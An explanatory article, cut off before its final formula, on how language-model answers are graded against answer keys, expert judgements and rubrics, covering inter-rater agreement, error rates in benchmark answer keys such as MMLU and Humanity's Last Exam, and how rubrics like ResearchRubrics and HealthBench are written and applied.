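# Grading language model answers against experts and gold labels: what it costs, how far it scales and which queries it misses

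## What is a gold standard for a language model's answers?

A gold standard is whatever evaluators treat as correct when they test a language model. They compare the model's answers with it and report how often, or how closely, the two match. It may be an answer key written before the test, or the judgement of people qualified in the field, such as doctors for medical advice. The answer or grade it supplies for a single item is that item's gold label.

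The term "gold standard" comes from medicine, where since about 1979 it has meant the best diagnostic test available under reasonable conditions, which doctors use to check newer tests. Even the best available test can be wrong, and so can a gold label for a language model's answer. Gold labels can also be expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, calls expert human graders the gold standard for judging quality and names the cost of human grading as one of the main bottlenecks in evaluation.

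### One headache, three questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. An evaluator could put this case to a language model in at least three ways, each with a different gold label.

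An examiner would describe the patient in full and ask which of four options is the most likely diagnosis, for example subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), cluster headache, meningitis or migraine. The gold label is the letter of the correct option. A program can compare it with the model's letter, so nobody with medical knowledge has to read the reply.

Without multiple-choice options, the gold label is a phrase, such as "subarachnoid haemorrhage". A program that compares strings can mark correct answers like "SAH" or "a bleed on the surface of the brain" as wrong, so a person or another model has to judge whether the answer means the same thing as the label.

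Removing the answer options can change the score a lot. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. It got 82.1% right with the options and 59.9% without them. On a harder benchmark, MedXpertQA, the figures were 23.2% and 19.3%. Some of the gap probably comes from information that the options give away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option on a popular exam benchmark without seeing the question. It got 39% right, while guessing would get 25%. Some of the gap may also come from the grading. Li and colleagues had a language model decide whether a free-text diagnosis matched the label. When two clinicians reviewed a sample of these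 decisions, they often called pairs that the model had rejected close or vague matches.

The student himself would send something like "My head really hurts, what should I do?" He might not mention that the pain came on suddenly. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed. The chatbot might reply with several paragraphs of possible causes, questions for the student and advice on where to go. Many different replies would be good, and a reply could name the right disease but give dangerous advice. Small differences in wording can also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

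For this version, Bean and colleagues needed two gold labels, which doctors supplied. One was the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The other was a list of relevant conditions, which for the headache included subarachnoid haemorrhage, cluster headache and meningitis. Bean and colleagues could use these labels to grade what the participant decided at the end of the conversation, but someone has to read the chatbot's messages to grade whether they were clear and whether the chatbot asked about the things a doctor would.

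The exam versions are closed questions, which each have one short answer that a grader can check against a key. Many different answers could satisfy the patient's message, so it is an open-ended query and no single key is enough to grade it. The usage distribution is the mix of queries people send to a model, and an evaluation's coverage is the share and kinds of those queries it can grade. A test made up entirely of closed questions may grade every item correctly and still have poor coverage.

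### Who grades, and how often an expert has to work

Chandak and colleagues describe grading as deciding whether a model's reply, R, belongs to A, the set of all correct answers to a question. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can write out A in full because the same point can be paraphrased in too many ways. The usual grading methods are different ways around this problem.

An answer key reduces A, the set of acceptable answers, to a single entry. In multiple choice, only one option counts as correct. Other questions need an answer that people write in only one way, such as a date.

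A reference answer is one correct answer written out in words. The grader checks whether the reply means the same as the reference, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. They distinguish this from grading without a reference, where the grader has to work out whether the reply is correct. Matching a reply to the short-answer headache question takes only a knowledge of medical vocabulary, while grading it without a reference takes the ability to make the diagnosis. Matching isn't always easier. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, anyone can check a drawing for a loop, but whether the drawing shows the same network as the reference can be very hard to compute when both are large.

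References can also hold more than one answer. For real patients' messages, Li and colleagues used three lists per message: plausible diagnoses, highly likely ones, and dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. Three language models, not doctors, proposed the entries, and a diagnosis went on a list if at least two models agreed. Two clinicians then checked 50 messages, and for ten of them both clinicians independently added something to the must-not-miss list. Evaluators call a label "gold" because they grade answers against it, so its source is worth checking in each case.

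Expert scoring is the most direct method. A qualified person reads the reply and marks it, perhaps from 1 to 5 or as pass or fail. This suits open-ended queries well because nobody has to foresee what a good reply will look like. But each mark applies to only one reply, so when a new model produces a new reply, an expert has to grade that too.

A rubric is a list of criteria by which graders mark an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They say a rubric should state its criteria in plain language, organise them, keep them independent of one another, and let different graders check each one and get the same result. They also distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric, which they regard as a forerunner of true rubrics, yields one overall judgement. An analytic rubric gives separate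 scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric breaks everything down into yes-or-no items. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, so each query can have its own list. For the student's message, a doctor might write "tells him to seek emergency care now", "mentions bleeding around the brain as a possibility" and "asks whether the pain came on suddenly". Each criterion usually carries points.

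In comparative judgement, the grader reads two replies and says which is better without scoring either, so they don't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. But this can hide the fact that both replies are bad. If both tell the student to sleep it off, the grader still has to pick one as better. Dev and colleagues add that the method is of limited use when there is no second reply to compare, or when evaluators need a finer scale. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing ten models with each other takes 45 comparisons per query.

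A model grader, also called an autograder or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that grades answers. It can take over most of the jobs above, from matching answers to a reference to choosing between two of them. Experts are still needed to check the model grader, usually by comparing its grades with their own on a sample of answers.

| Arrangement | The gold label | Who or what grades a new answer | When an expert has to work |
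|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | An option or exact string | A program | Once per question |
| Reference answer | A correct answer in words | A person or model that compares meanings | Once per question |
| Expert score | The expert's mark | The expert | For every new answer |
| Rubric | The grade that results when an expert applies the criteria | An expert, a trained non-expert or a model | Once per query to write it; for every new answer if experts also apply it |
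| Comparative judgement | The expert's preference | The expert | For every new pair |
| Model grader | Expert grades on a sample of answers | A language model | Once, to grade the sample; again when the grader or the task changes |

The cost of repeating an evaluation depends largely on the right-hand column. An answer key makes every model cheap to grade, while expert scoring takes as many hours of a doctor's time for the thousandth model as for the first.

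### Measuring agreement between graders

When a gold label is a person's judgement, an obvious check is whether a second qualified person would give the same label. Inter-rater agreement measures this. In its raw form, it is the fraction of items to which two graders give the same grade.

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark every one as safe or unsafe. The counts below come from a worked example about labelling dialogue in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), with doctors replacing the original annotators.

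| | Doctor B: unsafe | Doctor B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor A: safe | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 20 + 50 = 70 replies, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would have happened anyway. Doctor A marks 30% of replies unsafe and Doctor B marks 40%, so if each had handed out grades at random in those proportions, both would have said "unsafe" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the replies and "safe" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

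kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The denominator is the most agreement the doctors could have reached beyond chance, and they reached roughly a third of it. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

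Correcting for chance agreement has the most effect when one grade is much more common than the other. If two doctors each mark 95% of replies as safe, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so a raw agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Kappa has its own weakness in how it accounts for chance agreement. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater Reliability*, points out that the formula assumes graders guess on every item, independently and in fixed proportions. Trained graders rarely do this, so kappa may underestimate agreement. In a laboratory study McHugh describes, people and a machine looking for abnormal samples agreed on 94.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, yet admits that a laboratory director could not tell from these two numbers whether there was a serious problem. McHugh advises reporting both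 percent agreement and kappa, which seems right because each supplies something the other leaves out.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and can count a large disagreement (1 versus 5) as worse than a small one (4 versus 5).

Adjudication is the procedure for producing a single gold label when experts disagree. It might be a majority vote, a discussion, or a ruling by a senior colleague. Bean and colleagues used two procedures in one study. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, which removes disagreement partly by changing the question. For the list of conditions, four other doctors each listed the diagnoses they thought plausible, and the researchers combined these lists, so differences of opinion made the label broader.

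Even when annotators agree closely, their labels can be wrong. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Two doctors who learned the same outdated rule could also agree on a wrong answer. Agreement also does not establish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Doctors could agree perfectly on whether a chatbot's replies contain the right diagnosis, and the resulting score might still be a poor measure of whether the chatbot helps patients.

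### From treebanks to rubrics

Gold labels are much older than chatbots. For the Penn Treebank (1993), annotators recorded the grammatical structure of each sentence in a collection of English text, and researchers scored their parsing programs against those annotations. Grammar left relatively little room for opinion, but from the mid-1990s researchers also began to label meaning and the structure of conversations, and they grew more worried about subjectivity. In 1996 Jean Carletta proposed that the field adopt a form of kappa, which according to Artstein and Poesio quickly became the standard measure of agreement between annotators.

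Shared test sets started as a tool for funding decisions, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they became the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models of every kind. SQuAD (2016), a set of reading comprehension questions, uses an answer key in its simplest form, with a program checking whether the model's words match the stored answer.

Exam-style tests such as MMLU (2020) came next. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, some taken from human exams such as the US medical licensing exam. In August 2025, *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) listed both MMLU and the harder GPQA among the benchmarks that leading models had saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to tell the models apart. By then, experts had written Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of the hardest questions they could devise with known answers. The best score rose from 9.1% to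 26.6% within weeks of its release in early 2025, and scores have kept rising since.

Methods for grading open-ended answers developed alongside the exams. According to Chen and colleagues, evaluators mostly relied on overall judgements and single scores until 2023. G-Eval (2023) helped change that by having a language model score text on separate, named qualities. Expert-written rubrics for individual queries followed, and HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example in medicine. It pairs each synthetic health conversation with its own physician-written criteria, which evaluators can apply to every model they test.

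## Why are experts and answer keys trusted, and how often are they wrong?

HealthBench's criteria count as gold because doctors wrote them, and the exam version of the headache question has a gold label because someone with medical training decided which option was right. Both depend on qualified people usually being right. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s and found that it holds in some kinds of work and fails badly in others.

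### What makes an expert reliable

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure. In a 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues an expert sees predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with feedback on which judgements were right. A nurse who suspects that a premature baby has an infection soon learns from a blood test whether the suspicion was right. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but share prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein also warned against using an expert's confidence as a guide, because people can feel just as sure of intuitions they formed in an irregular environment.

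James Shanteau, another psychologist, had identified similar conditions in 1992 by comparing professions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises his work as showing that experts do best when they can break a problem into parts, check the result against a standard and get regular feedback. His good performers included chess masters, accountants and livestock judges, while his poor ones included parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists.

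Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company Forum AI builds expert-calibrated graders, suggest that diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may all meet these conditions. That seems generous, since Shanteau put intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Doctors also get less feedback from grading than from treating patients, because they almost never hear what happened to a person who followed a chatbot's reply they marked as safe. So there is good reason to trust the medical knowledge they bring to grading, but less reason to assume they are skilled at grading itself.

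Still, people outside a field do much worse on its hard questions. The best-known evidence is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have got 25%.

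The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. Answering is also harder than grading with a reference answer (see the previous section). But someone who can't find the right answer in half an hour probably can't tell a right reply from a plausible wrong one without a reference, so a specialist has to be involved at some point.

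Specialists scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised once they saw the intended answer. In about a quarter of cases, then, two qualified people gave different answers and neither had made an obvious slip. GPQA is now mostly of historical interest as a test of models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, dropped GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, from its index in September.

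Specialists also notice different things from other readers in a longer answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a system's answers to questions about their own papers. A model developer who read one answer, about the first trials of a microphone array, noted that it lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist saw that too, but also spotted an error in the sequence of tests. The answer had omitted the main early trial, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. This is a single example, and an especially favourable one for experts, because authors know their own papers better than most graders know their subjects.

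### Where simple rules do better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules usually did as well or better. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians were clearly ahead in only a small minority of studies. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and reported in 2005 that they struggled to beat even crude rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

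Long-range political forecasting fails both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so Tetlock's result is roughly what they would predict. Meehl's result is more awkward for people who grade chatbots, because clinicians had years of training and often the same information as the rule. One explanation is that a clinician, unlike a formula, may weigh the same facts differently from day to day.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, a 2021 paper by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, describes a different weakness. Clark's team asked crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written a series of stories, news articles and recipes. For texts by GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, the workers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Short training raised this to 55% at most. The workers explained their choices by pointing to grammar, spelling and style more often than to content.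 This suggests that fluent writing can mislead a reader who is working quickly, as expert graders often do. The study isn't direct evidence against using doctors as graders, because the workers weren't experts and recognising machine prose is a different task from recognising a bad diagnosis.

Goldfarb and colleagues reply that these findings count against unstructured judgement in particular. They read Meehl's work as showing that expertise becomes most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures. They also cite Tetlock's later research on "superforecasters", who combined careful methods with regular checks on their accuracy and did better than both unstructured experts and purely statistical approaches. Their reply fits how Meehl's rules worked. Someone who knew the field usually had to decide which facts went into the formula, which only combined them. A rubric divides the work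 similarly, since a doctor decides what a good reply should contain and simple addition produces the score.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers, then tested it with ten more scientists. The scientists tended to catch wrong or incomplete answers without the list, and seemed to notice subtle fabrications and bad citations they had missed once they used it. Some of that improvement may come from looking twice, since the study relied on observed sessions and interviews and did not compare the list with an unaided second look.

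I think how much structure can improve expert judgment depends on feedback. Meehl and Grove could check their rules against real outcomes, such as whether a prisoner broke parole, and forecasters eventually learn what happened.

 
Evaluators usually check a rubric against the opinions of other experts instead, so mistakes that the experts share can survive.

### How often answer keys are wrong

Answer keys avoid inconsistency altogether. Chandak and colleagues attribute the popularity of multiple choice to grading that is fast, objective and easy to automate. But if the key contains an error, a program will apply that error consistently too.

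Even a correct key can produce wrong grades. Chandak and colleagues gave a small model hard competition mathematics problems, once with answer options and once without. They compared the multiple-choice grades with a rule-based check of the model's own written answers. Agreement was only 0.26 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. In most mismatches, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options.

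The other source of error is the answer key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, which could be a wrong key, an unclear question, or a question with no correct option or more than one. Error rates varied widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had errors.

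Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be more careful, but its reviewers did not have to confirm every answer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers with graduate degrees went through the candidate questions in two rounds. The instructions in Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, allowed reviewers to skip checking an answer if they lacked the knowledge or if it would take more than five minutes. That probably applies to many questions at the edge of a specialist's ability.

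The way the makers selected questions also raised the share of questions with wrong keys. A question reached human review only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Scale Labs reports that 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. If, for illustration, 3% of the submissions had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. Any test that keeps the questions models fail will concentrate errors in this way.

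In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, used a literature-searching agent and human experts to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. For example, the key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element probably isn't a gas. In the exam makers' own check, experts disagreed with about 15% of the public answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

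The largest recheck, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 using corrections proposed by two independent teams of experts, and could not settle the other 689.

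Fewer than 73% of the keys are wrong, because many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. Changes in scores allow a better estimate. After the repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole exam and 38 points on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, they must make up about 26% of the exam's text-only part. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models compared, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of these repairs only fixed notation, so the wrong keys among them make up a smaller share of the exam, but the 689 unsettled questions must contain some wrong keys too.

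Models supplied evidence for the repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Alibaba's own models were among those tested, but its Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its rivals, which suggests that the repairs did not favour it in particular.

One of the wrong keys contained a mistake that a knowledgeable person could easily make. The question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second should accept if both are the same model. The key gave a rate slightly below 1, because computer hardware introduces small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 1, since the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware. Among questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged over a third of the mathematics answers to be wrong, but in physics, engineering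 and the humanities they marked around two-thirds or more as uncertain.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, had more errors than most answer keys. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. Although proofs are easier to verify than diagnoses, very few people can check problems this hard, and each check can take hours or days.

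Humanity's Last Exam now has cleaner versions, made by the same team. The team updates one, HLE-Rolling, with feedback from outside experts and intends it for when models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. Another, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, scoring 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half.

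### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that a share e of a test's labels is wrong, and that a model gives the truly correct answer to a share a of the questions, whether or not the label is right. On questions with a correct label, the model earns credit a share a of the time. On the others, it earns credit only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it never does that:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e)

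If the answer key's error rate, e, is 10%, a perfect model scores 90%. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 85.5% and 81%, so the gap between them shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5. The better model makes half as many mistakes as the other, but their apparent failure rates of 14.5% and 19% don't show this.

The table shows how many of a model's apparent failures come from the key when 10% of labels are wrong.

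| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent failures | Failures due to the key | Key's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 82.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 60% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 6.0% | 13% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 47% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. When Humanity's Last Exam came out and models scored below 10%, even a bad key barely lowered their scores, because they would have failed most of the affected questions anyway. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, two out of three apparent failures are mistakes in the key, which misleads developers who study those failures to improve the model.

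MMLU has probably reached this point. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models now score above 90% on it. If a model loses the mark on each of the 6.49% of questions that are flawed, it can score at most about 93.5%, and a model that scores 92% is getting more than 98% of the sound questions right. Some flawed questions are only unclear, and a good model may still earn the mark on them, so the true maximum is probably somewhat higher.

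The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of wrong labels in a key. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, so at most 22% of those labels can be wrong, unless the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key. It scored 58% on the knowledge half, where the limit is therefore 42%. Some of the 20-point gap could come from more wrong labels in the knowledge half, as well as from gaps in the model's knowledge.

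Models do sometimes match a wrong key. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues later repaired, models had scored between 8% and 20% before the repair. Some of those marks were deserved, because a repair to the wording can leave the right answer unchanged. To allow for the rest, let r be the share of wrongly labelled questions on which the model gives the key's wrong answer:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + r × e

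In multiple choice, r, the share of wrong labels a model matches, depends on how good the model is. A model that guesses among four options averages 25% whether or not the key is correct, while a perfect model loses a mark on every wrong label and scores 1 − e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. A model may also have memorised the test's answers during training, mistakes included. With 10% of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% that reproduces 60% of the wrong answers scores 87%, which ranks it above a model with a true accuracy of 95% that reproduces none of them and scores 85.5%. A score above 1 − e is a reason to suspect memorisation.

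Removing easy questions to keep a test difficult can raise the share of wrong answers in its key, because the questions that every model solves are the ones whose keys are most likely to be right. For its current index, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A question with a wrong key would almost always survive this cut. If three of the 70 had wrong keys and all three survived, the share of wrong keys would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

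Checking the questions where a strong model disagrees with the key has become a cheap way to find errors, and FutureHouse, Alibaba and Epoch AI all used models in their audits. But if the models make the same mistake as the key, nothing prompts anyone to recheck the question. These audits therefore find mostly the errors that lower scores and miss the ones that raise them. An evaluator who wants an unbiased error rate also needs experts to recheck a random sample, including questions the models appear to have got right.

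## How is a rubric written and applied?

An answer key needs only one right answer per question, but a rubric requires a dozen or more decisions about what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth, all of which affect the score. Scale AI's ResearchRubrics tests deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and then write a long report. It is unusually well documented. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, and they published the prompts, all 2,593 criteria and the instruction they gave their graders.

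### Choosing the prompt and writing the criteria

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts, on subjects from historical analysis to consumer purchases. The writers took ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions, then reworked them. The conference version of the paper, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), follows one prompt through this process. The first draft was a misspelled request to say whether social media is good or bad for us, with some examples. The final version asks for an analysis of several areas of society, weighing good and bad effects in each and citing academic studies, journalism and case studies. Three of the criteria changed like this:

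| First draft | Points | Final version | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it talk about "different stuff like politics"? | +1 | Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 |
| Did it mention government rules for the internet? | +3 | Highlights a policy or regulatory response in at least one area | +3 |
| Says things are bad for people's feelings without proof | −5 | Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 |

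Two graders could easily disagree about whether a report covers "different stuff", but they are more likely to agree on whether it covers five areas. The number is arbitrary, though, and a report that thoroughly covers four areas fails the criterion. The rewriting also made the query less like something a person might type and more like an essay assignment.

Other teams start from professional work. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built BigLaw Bench from time entries, the records lawyers keep of billable tasks. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its legal researchers turned these entries into prompts, some with documents attached, and wrote a separate rubric for each task. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 questions like those they or their clients would ask, and discouraged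 exam-style questions.

Akyürek and colleagues also say each criterion should be correct, cover exactly one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information a grader needs. Together, the criteria should describe a perfect response without overlapping, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

A grader without the writer's knowledge can apply a criterion if it includes the necessary information. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which describes a medical test with model-written rubrics, gives an example. A grader applying "mentions the creatinine value" has to look up a blood test in the patient's record, but can check "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" without it.

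These rules are hard to follow consistently. One PRBench rubric, for a question about keeping enough liquid assets through a market shock, has a single criterion that awards 10 points for stating all four steps on a list. A response that states only three of them gets none of those points.

Careful wording may also help less than these rules suggest. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that a criterion's wording and length and the reply's length together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed about a mark. But the study used criteria that HealthBench's doctors had already agreed on as a group, so it could not measure how much harm careless wording does.

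Sharma and colleagues sort their criteria into six types: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. Implicit requirements are things a well-informed person would expect although the prompt doesn't mention them, such as the side effects of a treatment. Writing these takes the most knowledge of the subject. But Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks, not a specialist in each prompt's subject. The writers chose subjects they knew, but "expert" still implies less subject knowledge here than in PRBench or HealthBench.

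### Assigning points

ResearchRubrics criteria carry between −5 and +5 points. Criteria worth 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning an answer is inadequate without them, and those worth 1 to 3 are optional improvements. Negative points also depend on severity, with −4 and −5 for errors that make an answer harmful or invalidate its reasoning. PRBench and HealthBench use a scale from −10 to +10. PRBench's rubric writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. Akyürek and colleagues believe this two-step process makes the points more consistent.

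Harvey gives negative points for false statements because a lawyer has to spend time finding and correcting them. A draft that contains one is less useful, even if nothing is missing.

None of this explains why one criterion should get 7 points and another 4. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its points without a transparent rationale. It instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them, which gives a reason for each criterion where a guideline exists. But a guideline on brain haemorrhage is unlikely to specify how many points a chatbot should get for explaining the danger in words a frightened student can follow.

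### Review and adjudication

Three people worked on each ResearchRubrics prompt. The first drafted the prompt and rubric, the second sent them back with comments until satisfied, and the third reviewed them independently and made the final changes. In the social media example, the first criterion went from 1 point to 5 in the second round, and the third person replaced "a few key areas" with "at least 5". Sharma and colleagues didn't let language models draft any criteria, because people who check a model's draft may stay too close to it.

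PRBench also had a second expert edit the first one's work. A program then checked the criteria against the writing rules, and staff reviewed a random sample by hand. Finally, independent experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and explained why. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. A typical PRBench rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so on average about one per rubric is open to dispute.

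HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests replies to clinicians instead of mostly to patients. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for medical staff, describes three rounds of physician work. The first physician has a conversation with the model, writes the rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician independently reviews the case's realism and difficulty and the rubric's quality. In the third round, a physician resolves remaining ambiguities and confirms that the rubric is clinically accurate. In all, 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed.

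OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate cases, chosen so that difficult cases were about 3.5 times as common as among the candidates. About a third of the final cases come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. Scores are therefore lower than they would be on routine requests. OpenMFM points out that the difficulty ratings came from conversations with OpenAI's models, which may distort comparisons with other companies' models.

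Selecting for difficulty can concentrate errors, as with Humanity's Last Exam. This happens here if a physician who is mistaken about a case rates a good reply as poor and writes the same mistake into the rubric. The second and third physicians are meant to catch such mistakes.

### Grading one criterion at a time

A grader reads the prompt, the reply and a criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, describes using a model to grade the reply on each criterion separately, which can take 10 to 20 model calls per conversation.

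Sharma and colleagues begin the instruction to their model graders with the possible marks. The grader must judge "ONLY on what is explicitly present in the document" and must not make "assumptions about implied or missing content". It must give its reasons, quote the passages it relied on and list anything missing. The instruction also includes the number of points the criterion is worth, which has no bearing on whether the reply meets it.

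Many criteria contain lists of examples. According to one note, these lists "contain correct answers but are not exhaustive." The grader may use them as guidance but should judge other answers for itself. For example, the regulation criterion in the social media rubric lists four American laws, but a report that instead discussed the European Union's Digital Services Act should still earn the 3 points.

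Some PRBench criteria use open lists, with examples after "e.g.", while others use closed lists, which require "at least 2 of the following" and name the acceptable items. A closed list needs less judgement from the grader, but a good answer that the rubric's writer didn't think of gets no credit.

Short examples seem to help model graders a little. When Sharma and colleagues included them, agreement between model graders and people rose by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had a language model expand each criterion into a sentence of about 100 words, agreement on yes-or-no marks fell by about 0.2. Some of that fall is probably unavoidable, because the added details make each criterion different from the one people had graded.

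Most rubrics allow only two marks, met and not met. Sharma and colleagues also tried a third, "partially satisfied", which counts for half the points. In their example, a report on social media meets the 5-point criterion, misses the 3-point one and partly commits the error worth −4. With three marks, it earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. With two marks, a partial match counts as not met, so there is no penalty and the report earns 5. Across the whole benchmark, half marks mostly raised scores. Google's research agent, for example, scored 67.7% with them and 61.5% without. But model graders agreed much less with people when half marks were allowed, which is a good reason to prefer two marks when a model does the grading.

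### From marks to a score

The usual formula is:

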